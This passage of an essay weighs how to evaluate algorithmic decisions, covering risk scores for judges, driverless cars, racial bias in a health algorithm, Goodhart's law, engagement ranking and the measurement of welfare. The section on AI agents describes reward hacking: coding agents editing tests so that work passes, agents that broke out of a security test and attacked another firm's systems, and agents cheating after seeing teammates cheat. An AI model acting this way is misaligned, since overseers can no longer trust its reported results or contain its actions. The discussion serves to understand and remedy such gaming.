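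Tests on old scans are cheaper than tests in live screening, but less informative. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's software found 54.1 per cent of cancers in 115,973 past British mammograms, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. When the researchers ran the software alongside live screening at 12 sites, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that its threshold needed resetting.

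### Risk scores for judges

In many parts of the United States, judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone who has just been arrested. One such score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime if released. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment in Utah in which the judge saw the PSA only in randomly selected cases.

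Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 42 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and in 48 per cent when they had. The share of people required to post cash bail fell from 82 to 76 per cent. Most of the change came in cases where the PSA recommended release without bail. In those cases, judges required bail 80 per cent of the time when they had not seen the recommendation and 72 per cent when they had. The presentation gives the sample as 7,000 cases, but its table of decisions adds up to 8,986.

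The score changed decisions, but agreeing with a score does not in itself benefit anyone. Imai and colleagues judge the decisions by sorting people into four groups according to what they would do under each one. "Safe" people commit no new crime either way, and "risky" people commit one either way. "Preventable" cases commit a crime only if released without bail. "Backlash" cases commit one only if bail is imposed, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. Bail prevents crime only in the preventable group, and a risk score cannot separate that group from the risky one because people in both would offend if released.

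Comparing what would happen with and without an intervention can reverse a decision. Suppose a new crime counts as 1 unit of harm and imposing bail counts as 0.2. One man has a 60 per cent chance of offending if released and 55 per cent under bail. Another has a 30 per cent chance if released and 5 per cent under bail. An evaluator who ignores crimes committed under bail compares 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.2, and imposes bail on both. If those crimes are counted, the expected harm of bail for the first man is 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75, which is more than 0.6, so he should be released even though he is more likely to offend. For the second man it is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so bail should be imposed.

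In Imai and colleagues' preliminary results, too, the recommendations became more lenient when crimes under bail were counted. Whether seeing the PSA led to better decisions depended on the weights, and the answer was ambiguous for more combinations of weights when those crimes were included. In an earlier experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai's group found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behavior.

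Their method also allows a weight for regret, such as a penalty for jailing someone who would have been harmless if released. Many consequentialists would set this weight to zero because they value only the outcome that actually happens, though they still need to consider the alternative in order to choose well.

### Driverless cars and the average driver

Nobody has randomly assigned city traffic to human and computer drivers, so evaluations of driverless cars have to use other data to estimate how human drivers would have done. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles driven up to June 2026. The company found 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026.

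In a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers explained how they build the human benchmark. They divide the number of crashes in police records by estimates of the miles people drive, and match the vehicle types, road types and parts of each city to those where Waymo operates. They also allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which the American road safety regulator puts at about a third of those with injuries. If the 82 per cent reduction includes this allowance, leaving it out would lower the reduction to about 74 per cent. Because the reduction would still be large, there is reason to trust its direction more than its exact size.

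Other differences are harder to adjust for. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, while a driverless taxi travels empty between passengers. Deaths are also too rare to compare well. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

The benchmark is also an average of all human driving, including driving by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18, a reduction of 82 per cent. If sobriety and attention would have prevented 40 of the 100, the reduction compared with a careful driver is 70 per cent. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis should use the 82 per cent figure if the taxis replace average driving. A sober person choosing how to get home should use the 70 per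 cent figure. Neither figure applies to passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, since the taxi adds a car journey. The best alternative for a city might be a different measure, such as lower speed limits or automatic braking in ordinary cars.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the gap between prediction and intervention to argue against predictive optimisation in general, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They looked through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight to study closely. The eight included COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal courts, and tools that screen job applicants, borrowers and families suspected of mistreating children.

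Wang and colleagues raise seven objections. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the quantity predicted is often a poor proxy for what matters. The people a model learned from differ from those it is used on, and social outcomes are hard to predict in any case. Error rates differ between groups, people have little chance to contest a decision, and some will learn to game the system. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. In the abstract of the published version (2024), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues state the thesis less sharply, as a failure of predictive optimisation "on its own terms".

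Those terms are the developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and a system can fall short of them and still be better than what it replaced. The standard of "partial evidence" is also easy to meet, since it includes findings about similar systems and Wang and colleagues' own reasoning. Most of the seven objections apply to people as well. A judge who relies on experience learns about arrests instead of crimes, and rarely finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if free.

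Defenders of algorithms often start from that comparison. Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that algorithms can avoid two faults of human judgement, bias and noise. Bias includes giving too much weight to a recent case that seemed similar. Noise means that the same facts lead to different decisions, for example before and after lunch. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but cite evidence that COMPAS predicts no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a formula with two inputs predicts about as well as COMPAS does with 137. The second finding counts against COMPAS but not against algorithms in general, since a two-input formula is also an algorithm, and a cheap one that defendants can understand.

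The other main reply concerns cost. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that a hospital may have good reason to use a system that is less accurate than a doctor. Suppose doctors find 95 of every 100 cases of a disease and software finds 93, at a third of the cost per patient. If a hospital can afford to have doctors examine 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, they will find 95 cases. For the same money, software can examine 30,000 people and find 279 of the 300 who are ill. A faster system can also be worth using despite lower accuracy, if earlier diagnosis makes treatment work better.

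The argument depends on how the hospital uses the savings. If it examines the same 10,000 people and keeps the money, two more of them go undiagnosed and no patient gains. Mainz and colleagues accept this condition and acknowledge that some uses of the savings may be unjust even when they raise total welfare. They suggest comparing the software with the best doctor who is reasonably available, since the best doctor in the country cannot see every patient. The three returned to the subject in *Cost-effectiveness and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

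In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) divided the benefits to society of several algorithms, in areas including medicine and criminal justice, by their net cost to the government. Every ratio was infinite, which is the value given by convention to a policy that benefits people and saves the government money. The ratio gives little indication of size, because a scheme that saves a thousand dollars gets the same score as one that saves a billion. Ludwig and colleagues take the result as a case for more development and careful evaluation, not necessarily for wider use.

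The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues allow that a system may be legitimate if no alternative avoids its faults without causing other serious harm. The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody has measured the alternatives. A consequentialist has reason to put it on developers where they hold the data and mistakes are hard to undo, as when a court jails someone. The case for doing so is weaker where delay also causes harm, as when a hospital keeps making its present errors while it waits for proof.

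### The moral cost of finding out

Randomised trials answer many of these questions, but they give some people the worse option. A consequentialist weighs that loss against the value of what everyone learns. Suppose a new tool could be used on a million people, with a 60 per cent chance that it prevents one serious harm per 100 people and a 40 per cent chance that it causes one. Giving it to everyone at once would prevent 2,000 harms on average. A trial could instead give it to 10,000 people and compare them with 10,000 others to find out whether it prevents or causes harm. The trial would prevent 20 harms on average. The other 980,000 people would then get the tool only if it works, which would prevent another 5,880 on average.

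The trial is nearly three times as good as immediate adoption, but about 100 people in it still suffer, either because they received a harmful tool or because they did not receive one that works. The calculation also assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that waiting has no downside. A tool whose effects take years to appear, such as a lending model, may be out of date before the trial ends.

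Critics of this reasoning say that it justifies using some people as a means of helping others. Medical ethics therefore normally requires consent, and many ethicists also require equipoise, or real uncertainty about which option is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise should mean disagreement among experts. On that view, a doctor who leans 60 to 40 towards a treatment may still enrol patients, as long as other competent doctors lean the other way. A pure consequentialist could approve a trial even without such disagreement if enough future patients stood to gain.

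Consent is harder to obtain outside medicine. Someone who has just been arrested cannot easily refuse, and a judge cannot let defendants pick the procedure they prefer. The Utah experiment reduced the problem by randomising what the judge saw and leaving every decision about bail to the judge. The researchers would have learned more by randomising bail itself, but that would have meant jailing people at random. Because bail was not randomised, Imai and colleagues have to assume that they have all the information the judge used in order to estimate the best decision for each kind of defendant.

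Trials are easiest to defend when there isn't enough of something for everyone who qualifies. If a city has 500 places on a training scheme and 1,000 equally qualified applicants, it has to turn away 500 people however it chooses, and choosing by lottery creates a fair comparison group at no extra cost. Wang and colleagues also recommend partial lotteries, but their reason is that nobody can predict well which qualified applicants will succeed.

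In studies published in 2019, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that many participants objected to randomly comparing two policies, although they did not object to imposing either one on everybody. But an authority that applies an untested algorithm to everyone exposes more people to an unknown risk than a trial would, and without a comparison group it may never find out what the algorithm did.

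## When the measured quantity is not the thing that matters

Even a well-run trial misleads if it records the wrong outcome. A court that sets bail cares about crime but can count only arrests. Crime is the construct, the thing the evaluator cares about, and arrests are a proxy, a measurable substitute for it.

Some proxies are poor from the start because they never closely tracked what they were meant to measure, or did so only for some people. Others are good proxies until people or programs start optimising for them. Data collected before then can reveal the first problem but usually not the second.

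### From construct to metric

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows from the social sciences the idea that every measurement rests on assumptions, any of which may be false. COMPAS, the court risk score, is meant to measure the risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This proxy misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of innocent people.

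Suppose 40 per cent of released defendants in each of two districts commit a new crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the records show reoffending rates of 20 and 10 per cent. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and it will appear accurate in any test against the same records.

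The next error occurs when someone records the proxy. Britain's Universal Credit system used monthly income to decide how much benefit a person needed. Income was a reasonable proxy for need, but the system recorded it over the wrong dates. Human Rights Watch, as Jacobs and Wallach relate, found that the system could count a £1,000 wage paid on 30 March and another paid on 29 April as £2,000 earned in one month, and so reduce the benefit.

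The last step computes a metric from the data, and the formula can leave out something important even when the data are correct. The British scheme for allocating donated livers, for example, has counted only the first five years of a patient's survival.

Random errors do less damage than errors that consistently go in one direction. Repeated measurements with a ruler scatter around a person's true height, so their average is close to it. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men by more, so averaging more profiles gives a more precise estimate that is still too high. Similarly, *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that an employer that uses past salary to measure the quality of applicants carries existing pay gaps between men and women into its hiring.

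A proxy may also track something else altogether. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of which entries in medical records best predicted a stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which causes strokes. The records showed strokes only in people who had seen a doctor, had the right tests and received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to find people who use a lot of health care.

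*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the checks that Jacobs and Wallach recommend, including whether a proxy agrees with other measures of the same construct and whether it also measures a different one. Stroke diagnoses would probably pass the first check, since most people with a diagnosis have had a stroke, but they would probably fail the second.

### Spending in place of health need

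American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, from a class of tools that the industry applies to about 200 million people a year. They had the product's scores, inputs and target, along with the medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

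The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3 per cent of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients.

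The software was, however, nearly unbiased as a forecast of spending. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes of the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and prejudice among doctors. A more accurate forecast of spending would not have closed the gap in health, because it would have reflected the lower spending more closely.

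The study's best-known figure is that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. They used illnesses recorded in the same year that the score was supposed to predict, so the figure indicates the size of the gap but is not a forecast of what better software could achieve.

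Their other experiment is closer to what a hospital could do. They trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the target, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target of the model | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
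| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A utilitarian who gives no weight to race still has reason to prefer the third model, because it reaches 41 per cent more illness than the first with the same number of places. A hospital that only wants to save money also has little reason to keep the first model. The programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the second model identifies more of the spending on emergencies while raising the share of Black patients among those selected by half.

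The count of illnesses is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it probably understates need among people who see doctors less, as the spending target did. It also measures how ill patients are, but the choice should depend on how much the programme would help them.

The maker of the software repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted spending, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They tested this target on past data, and the maker and the researchers planned to build a better version for a later release.

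New York State reacted quickly. Optum, which sold the software, is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, and in October 2019 the state told UnitedHealth to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not disadvantage Black patients. In 2024 a federal rule barred health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools, and required them to look for tools that use traits such as race as an input. That search alone would not have revealed the racial gap in Optum's software, which never used race as an input. In 2023 Wang and colleagues included one of Optum's tools in their eight case studies, which they limited to tools still in use.

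### How optimisation spoils a proxy

Medical spending failed as a proxy without anyone gaming it, whereas Goodhart's law concerns proxies that fail because somebody relies on them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tended to break down once central banks used them to control inflation. The law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

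*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from the quantity that matters. The simplest, called regressional, results from selection. A proxy equals the quantity that matters plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also favours cases where the error raised the score. Suppose a program scores job applicants, and that ability and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. An applicant who scores 20 points above the mean is then, on average, only 10 points above the mean in ability.

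*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since an employer who knows the size of the error can adjust for it. Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because an employer who halves everyone's distance from the average corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, and so still hires the same people.

Whether selection does harm depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve, higher scores still mean better applicants. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme merit, a higher score means a worse result among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

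A cruder case shows why the strength of selection matters. Suppose the program normally gives applicants between 0 and 50 points, but misreads one CV in 1,000 and adds 100 points to its score. If an employer has a million applicants and interviews the top 100,000, it will hardly notice the error, because only 1 per cent of the interviewees will have misread CVs. But if it interviews only the top 1,000, all of them will have misread CVs, and they will be no better than applicants picked at random.

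The second variant, extremal, occurs when optimisation pushes a program beyond the range of the data it learned from. A lending model may correctly learn from loans of up to £20,000 that larger loans earn more, and then recommend lending £200,000 to a customer who cannot repay it.

In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the construct but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbots. Developers often train these with a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. The chatbot then produces longer answers that are no better.

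In the last variant, adversarial, someone with other aims games the metric by changing their behaviour. Thomas and Uminsky report that software in at least 22 American states graded essays largely on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. Computer-generated gibberish with many sophisticated words scored well.

People gamed targets long before software existed. In the 2000s, England set hospitals a target for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent said they had been.

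Cheating can also harm people who do not cheat. Some American school districts judge teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. If one teacher alters pupils' answers to raise their scores, those scores are likely to fall the next year, and an honest teacher who takes over the class may lose their job.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies choose which posts to show largely by predicting engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and time spent looking. They use engagement as a proxy for what users value. Google stated this assumption in 2012, when it wrote that longer viewing on YouTube signalled happier viewers.

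Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the assumption on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

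Averaged over all posts, users preferred the engagement ranking very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement ranking also chose posts that expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and users felt worse about that side after reading them. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. An evaluator who looked only at time spent, or only at average satisfaction, would have missed the dissatisfaction with political posts.

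Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's posts, about 20 in all, by their answers about what they wanted to see. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's choice, but almost entirely because the re-ranking removed posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The posts people asked for may have included some that confirmed what they already believed.

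When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favour of posts without such hostility, attacks became much rarer and readers did not see more from their own side. The change adds a value that users did not choose, so somebody has to defend it on other grounds, such as its effects on people who never see the posts.

Platforms face practical obstacles as well. Few users answer surveys, whereas everyone who opens the site produces engagement data, and companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer. The experiment had only a small pool of posts to re-rank, and Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had already selected about half of them. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

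The study also measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Northwestern University (2026) described a two-month comparison of feeds covering about 20 million posts. One feed ranked very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic lower, and favoured posts likely to start a constructive conversation. It reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. If a large platform adopted such a feed, its prediction of toxicity would become a target in turn, and people who wanted to spread insults would learn to phrase them in ways the software did not recognise.

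### When the optimiser is an AI agent

Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a program collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted, as the boat-racing agent did by circling for points. Thomas and Uminsky mention a Go-playing program that learned to pass forever. Such cases used to look like curiosities. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider deliberate manipulation of the proxy because its models were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

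Stronger agents now write software, run commands and work for hours without supervision. Suppose a company scores a coding agent by the share of 1,000 tasks on which its code passes automatic tests, and the agent can solve 700 of them properly. The agent then finds a shortcut, such as editing the tests, that works on 400 tasks, half of which it could have solved properly. If it takes the shortcut wherever it can, its score rises from 70 to 90 per cent, while the number of tasks it solves properly falls from 700 to 500.

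Past data does not reveal this problem. Passing the tests may have been an excellent proxy for working code while humans wrote the code, because programmers who edited the tests would probably have lost their jobs. The proxy depended on that restraint, which nobody had needed to write down. An agent also searches through many more possible actions than its designers can list, so it may find a loophole that no person was looking for. It need not intend to deceive, since training that rewards high scores will reinforce whatever behavior produced them.

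Two findings from 2026 suggest that the problem goes beyond isolated tricks. After investigating AI agents that broke out of a security test and attacked another company's systems, the evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. In November the researcher Sumer Vaid reported experiments in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Testing agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat.

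### Testing the remedies

The most common advice is to use several metrics. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. If an agent can game each of three metrics half the time, and the metrics' weaknesses are unrelated, it can game all three only one time in eight. But if all three are computed from the same activity log, it may be able to game them together half the time. Several metrics built on insurance claims would have shared the fault in the spending target.

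Combining the metrics into one score creates a new single target. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) keeps them separate on a "Human Impact Scorecard", which can mix numbers with written assessments of how a system affects different parts of people's lives. This preserves information, but a hospital choosing between two products must still decide how large a loss on one measure it will accept for a gain on another.

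Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, suggest relying less on maximisation and more on setting boundaries and reacting quickly when something goes wrong, as legal systems do. They acknowledge that this fails when too many people push at the boundaries. It also works better for reversible harms than for permanent ones.

A related proposal, called quantilisation, is to optimise less hard by having a program pick at random from among the better options instead of always taking the best. In the example of the misread CVs, an employer who drew 1,000 interviewees at random from the top 100,000 applicants would get about ten whose CVs were misread, instead of 1,000. The employer would miss some excellent applicants, however, and would have to judge how large a group to draw from.

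Evaluators can also hide a metric or change it from time to time. People cannot aim precisely at a measure they do not know, but secrecy does not improve a poor proxy, and it makes decisions harder for rejected applicants to contest. Every published score also reveals something about how the evaluator calculated it, and the agents in METR's investigation went to great lengths to find out more. Changing the metric makes gaming less worthwhile, but it also makes results from before and after the change hard to compare.

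Random checks avoid some of these problems. If gaming gains 1 unit when it goes unnoticed and a check catches one case in ten, a penalty of more than 9 units makes gaming a loss on average. A measure that nobody is rewarded for can also serve as a check. The patient survey revealed the problem in English hospitals partly because managers had no target for the survey results.

Qualitative review can catch problems that no metric covers. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can choose all the right metrics in advance because nobody can foresee everything users will experience. Someone who reads a coding agent's work will notice if it edited the tests. But reviewers can read only a fraction of what a fast program produces, and an agent rewarded for pleasing them may learn to write what looks convincing.

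Auditing the target variable is the best remedy for a proxy that was poor from the start. An auditor compares the target with a better measure for a sample of cases, separately for each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with spending and illness. This requires access to the target and to real outcomes, which companies seldom give to outsiders. Since an audit uses past data, evaluators have to repeat it once people or agents begin to respond to the metric.

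### The proxies in human judgement

Defenders of metrics reply that people who decide without them also use proxies but don't state them. An experienced manager who hires by instinct may be responding to an accent or a firm handshake. Wang and colleagues, although critical of predictive software, accept that people can make decisions without stating their goals even vaguely.

The hospital study offers some support. Doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, and could have corrected for the software's fault. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with an expected 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test. If the hospital had chosen the patients with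 the worst predicted health, 29.2 per cent would have been Black. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the records do not show, such as knowing who would use the help, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

Because the software had a written target, researchers could test it, find the fault and try another. A doctor's intuition takes longer to change. This is a strong argument for stating proxies openly, but a weaker one for letting software act on them. A doctor who knows that a patient missed appointments for lack of childcare can set the score aside, whereas software that uses only insurance claims will count the missed care as a sign of good health. People can also change their behavior to meet a stated target, which they can't do with a doctor's unspoken habits.

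## Putting different benefits and harms on one scale

An auditor can check medical spending against illness, and illness against a better measure of health, but these checks have to end at some final standard. For a utilitarian, that standard is welfare, and all the other measures are proxies for it. To add up an algorithm's effects, a utilitarian has to know what welfare consists of and measure it on a scale that means the same for everyone affected.

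### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

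The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses a well-known objection to hedonism. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, so they seem to care about more than how life feels. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance is a useful habit, because people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake.

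Desire theorists can explain the refusal, since someone who wants to write a novel does not write one on the machine. But Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure and causes a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy with another free dose. Each dose satisfies a desire, but nobody has a reason to start taking it. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about life as a whole, or by counting only the desires people would have if they were well informed.

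Critics call objective lists elitist because the lists count things as good even for people who get no joy from them. Some philosophers answer that knowledge or friendship benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it.

A broken leg is bad on all three accounts, but the value of a product such as a companion chatbot is more likely to depend on which account is used, because people may enjoy or crave it without getting much else from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that ranged from acting cold and formal to acting warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

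On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The warm versions also improved mood by 2.5 points more, and that benefit shrank too. People who had used them felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, the warm versions had made no discernible difference to emotional health or to loneliness and social ties.

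A hedonist who relied on the mood ratings would call the warm chatbot a small and shrinking benefit. A simple desire theorist would rate it more highly for people who keep using it, because it creates a wish for company and then satisfies it. This is uncomfortably close to Parfit's drug, except that these users enjoyed the conversations. An objective list theorist who looked for gains in friendship would find no improvement in people's ties with each other. The warm versions also made participants more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, which is a further loss if the list includes knowledge and the belief is false.

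Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Some of these people may have been classified this way by chance, since four weeks of ratings are noisy. But the pattern was more common among people with warm versions, with about one extra case for every 23 users. Because participants were assigned to versions at random, chance differences between individuals do not easily explain this gap.

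### What adding welfare requires

Even after an evaluator has settled on one account of welfare, whether they can add up different people's welfare depends on the scale used to measure it. An ordinal scale gives only an order. If a user prefers feed A to feed B and feed B to feed C, either 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1 can represent that ranking. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also makes differences meaningful. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Plato's claim that a just person's life is 729 times happier than an unjust person's, which Jenkins and Nericcio recall, could be right only if happiness can be measured on a ratio scale.

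John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles can provide an interval scale. If a user is indifferent between feed B and a coin toss between feeds A and C, then B's value on that scale is halfway between the values of A and C. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that such choices only reveal attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

Even if each person's values are measured on an interval scale, they cannot be added across people when the scales are separate. Suppose feed X is worth 8 to Ann and feed Y is worth 6, while Ben's values are 3 and 4. X has the higher total, 11 to 10. But the unit of Ben's scale is arbitrary, so tripling his numbers to 9 and 12 describes his preferences equally well. Y then has the higher total, 18 to 17. Adding 50 to both of Ben's numbers would not change the ranking, because it would raise both totals equally.

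Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that utilitarians have to compare gains and losses between people. They therefore need a common unit of utility but not a common zero, at least when the same people exist whichever option they choose. A follower of Rawls who wants to help the worst-off person has to compare levels of utility instead, to find out who that is.

Many economists have denied that either comparison means anything. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." Arrow agreed, and proved that without such comparisons no method of combining people's preferences into a social ranking can meet a few modest conditions. Even Jeremy Bentham had doubts. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes his remark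 that adding up different people's happiness is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Binmore thinks that if welfare could not be compared, there would be almost nothing left to say in rational ethics.

Harsanyi's answer was that the same psychological laws apply to everybody. He wrote the welfare of person i as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Aᵢ stands for the person's circumstances and resources, and Rᵢ for the traits that explain their tastes, which come from genes, upbringing and experience. The function V is the same for everyone, so anyone who knew it could put Ann and Ben on one scale. Nobody knows it, so people rely on rough estimates and often get them wrong, especially across cultures. But Harsanyi pointed out that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He gave up on comparing people only in unusual cases, such as those who claim to get great joy from a very obscure kind of abstract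 art, because he could not tell whether they really did or were deceiving themselves. An evaluator has the same difficulty with someone who calls a chatbot their closest friend.

List accepts the sceptics' claim that several rival ways of assigning welfare could fit everything anyone observes about people's behaviour, but rejects their conclusion. Rival translations of a language may also fit all the evidence, yet people manage to translate because they share conventions. Evaluators can likewise fix a scale by giving certain states a moral significance, or by assuming a constant link between welfare and something they can observe.

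One rule for comparing benefits and harms between people scores everyone's best outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. It is simple, but it gives boredom the same score as torture if each is someone's worst outcome. Binmore's *Natural Justice* traces the standards people actually share to cultural evolution. That would explain why members of one society often agree about who needs help more, but another society might not agree with them.

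### Money and the value of a statistical life

One scale that governments and companies use is willingness to pay, which values a benefit at the most money people would give up for it. This suits desire theorists, and it covers almost anything that people can imagine buying. But a pound matters more to someone who has less money. If a rich user would pay £200 a year to keep their data private and a poor user would pay £20, the poor user may still care more about privacy. Jenkins and Nericcio object that the measure systematically inflates the priorities of the rich.

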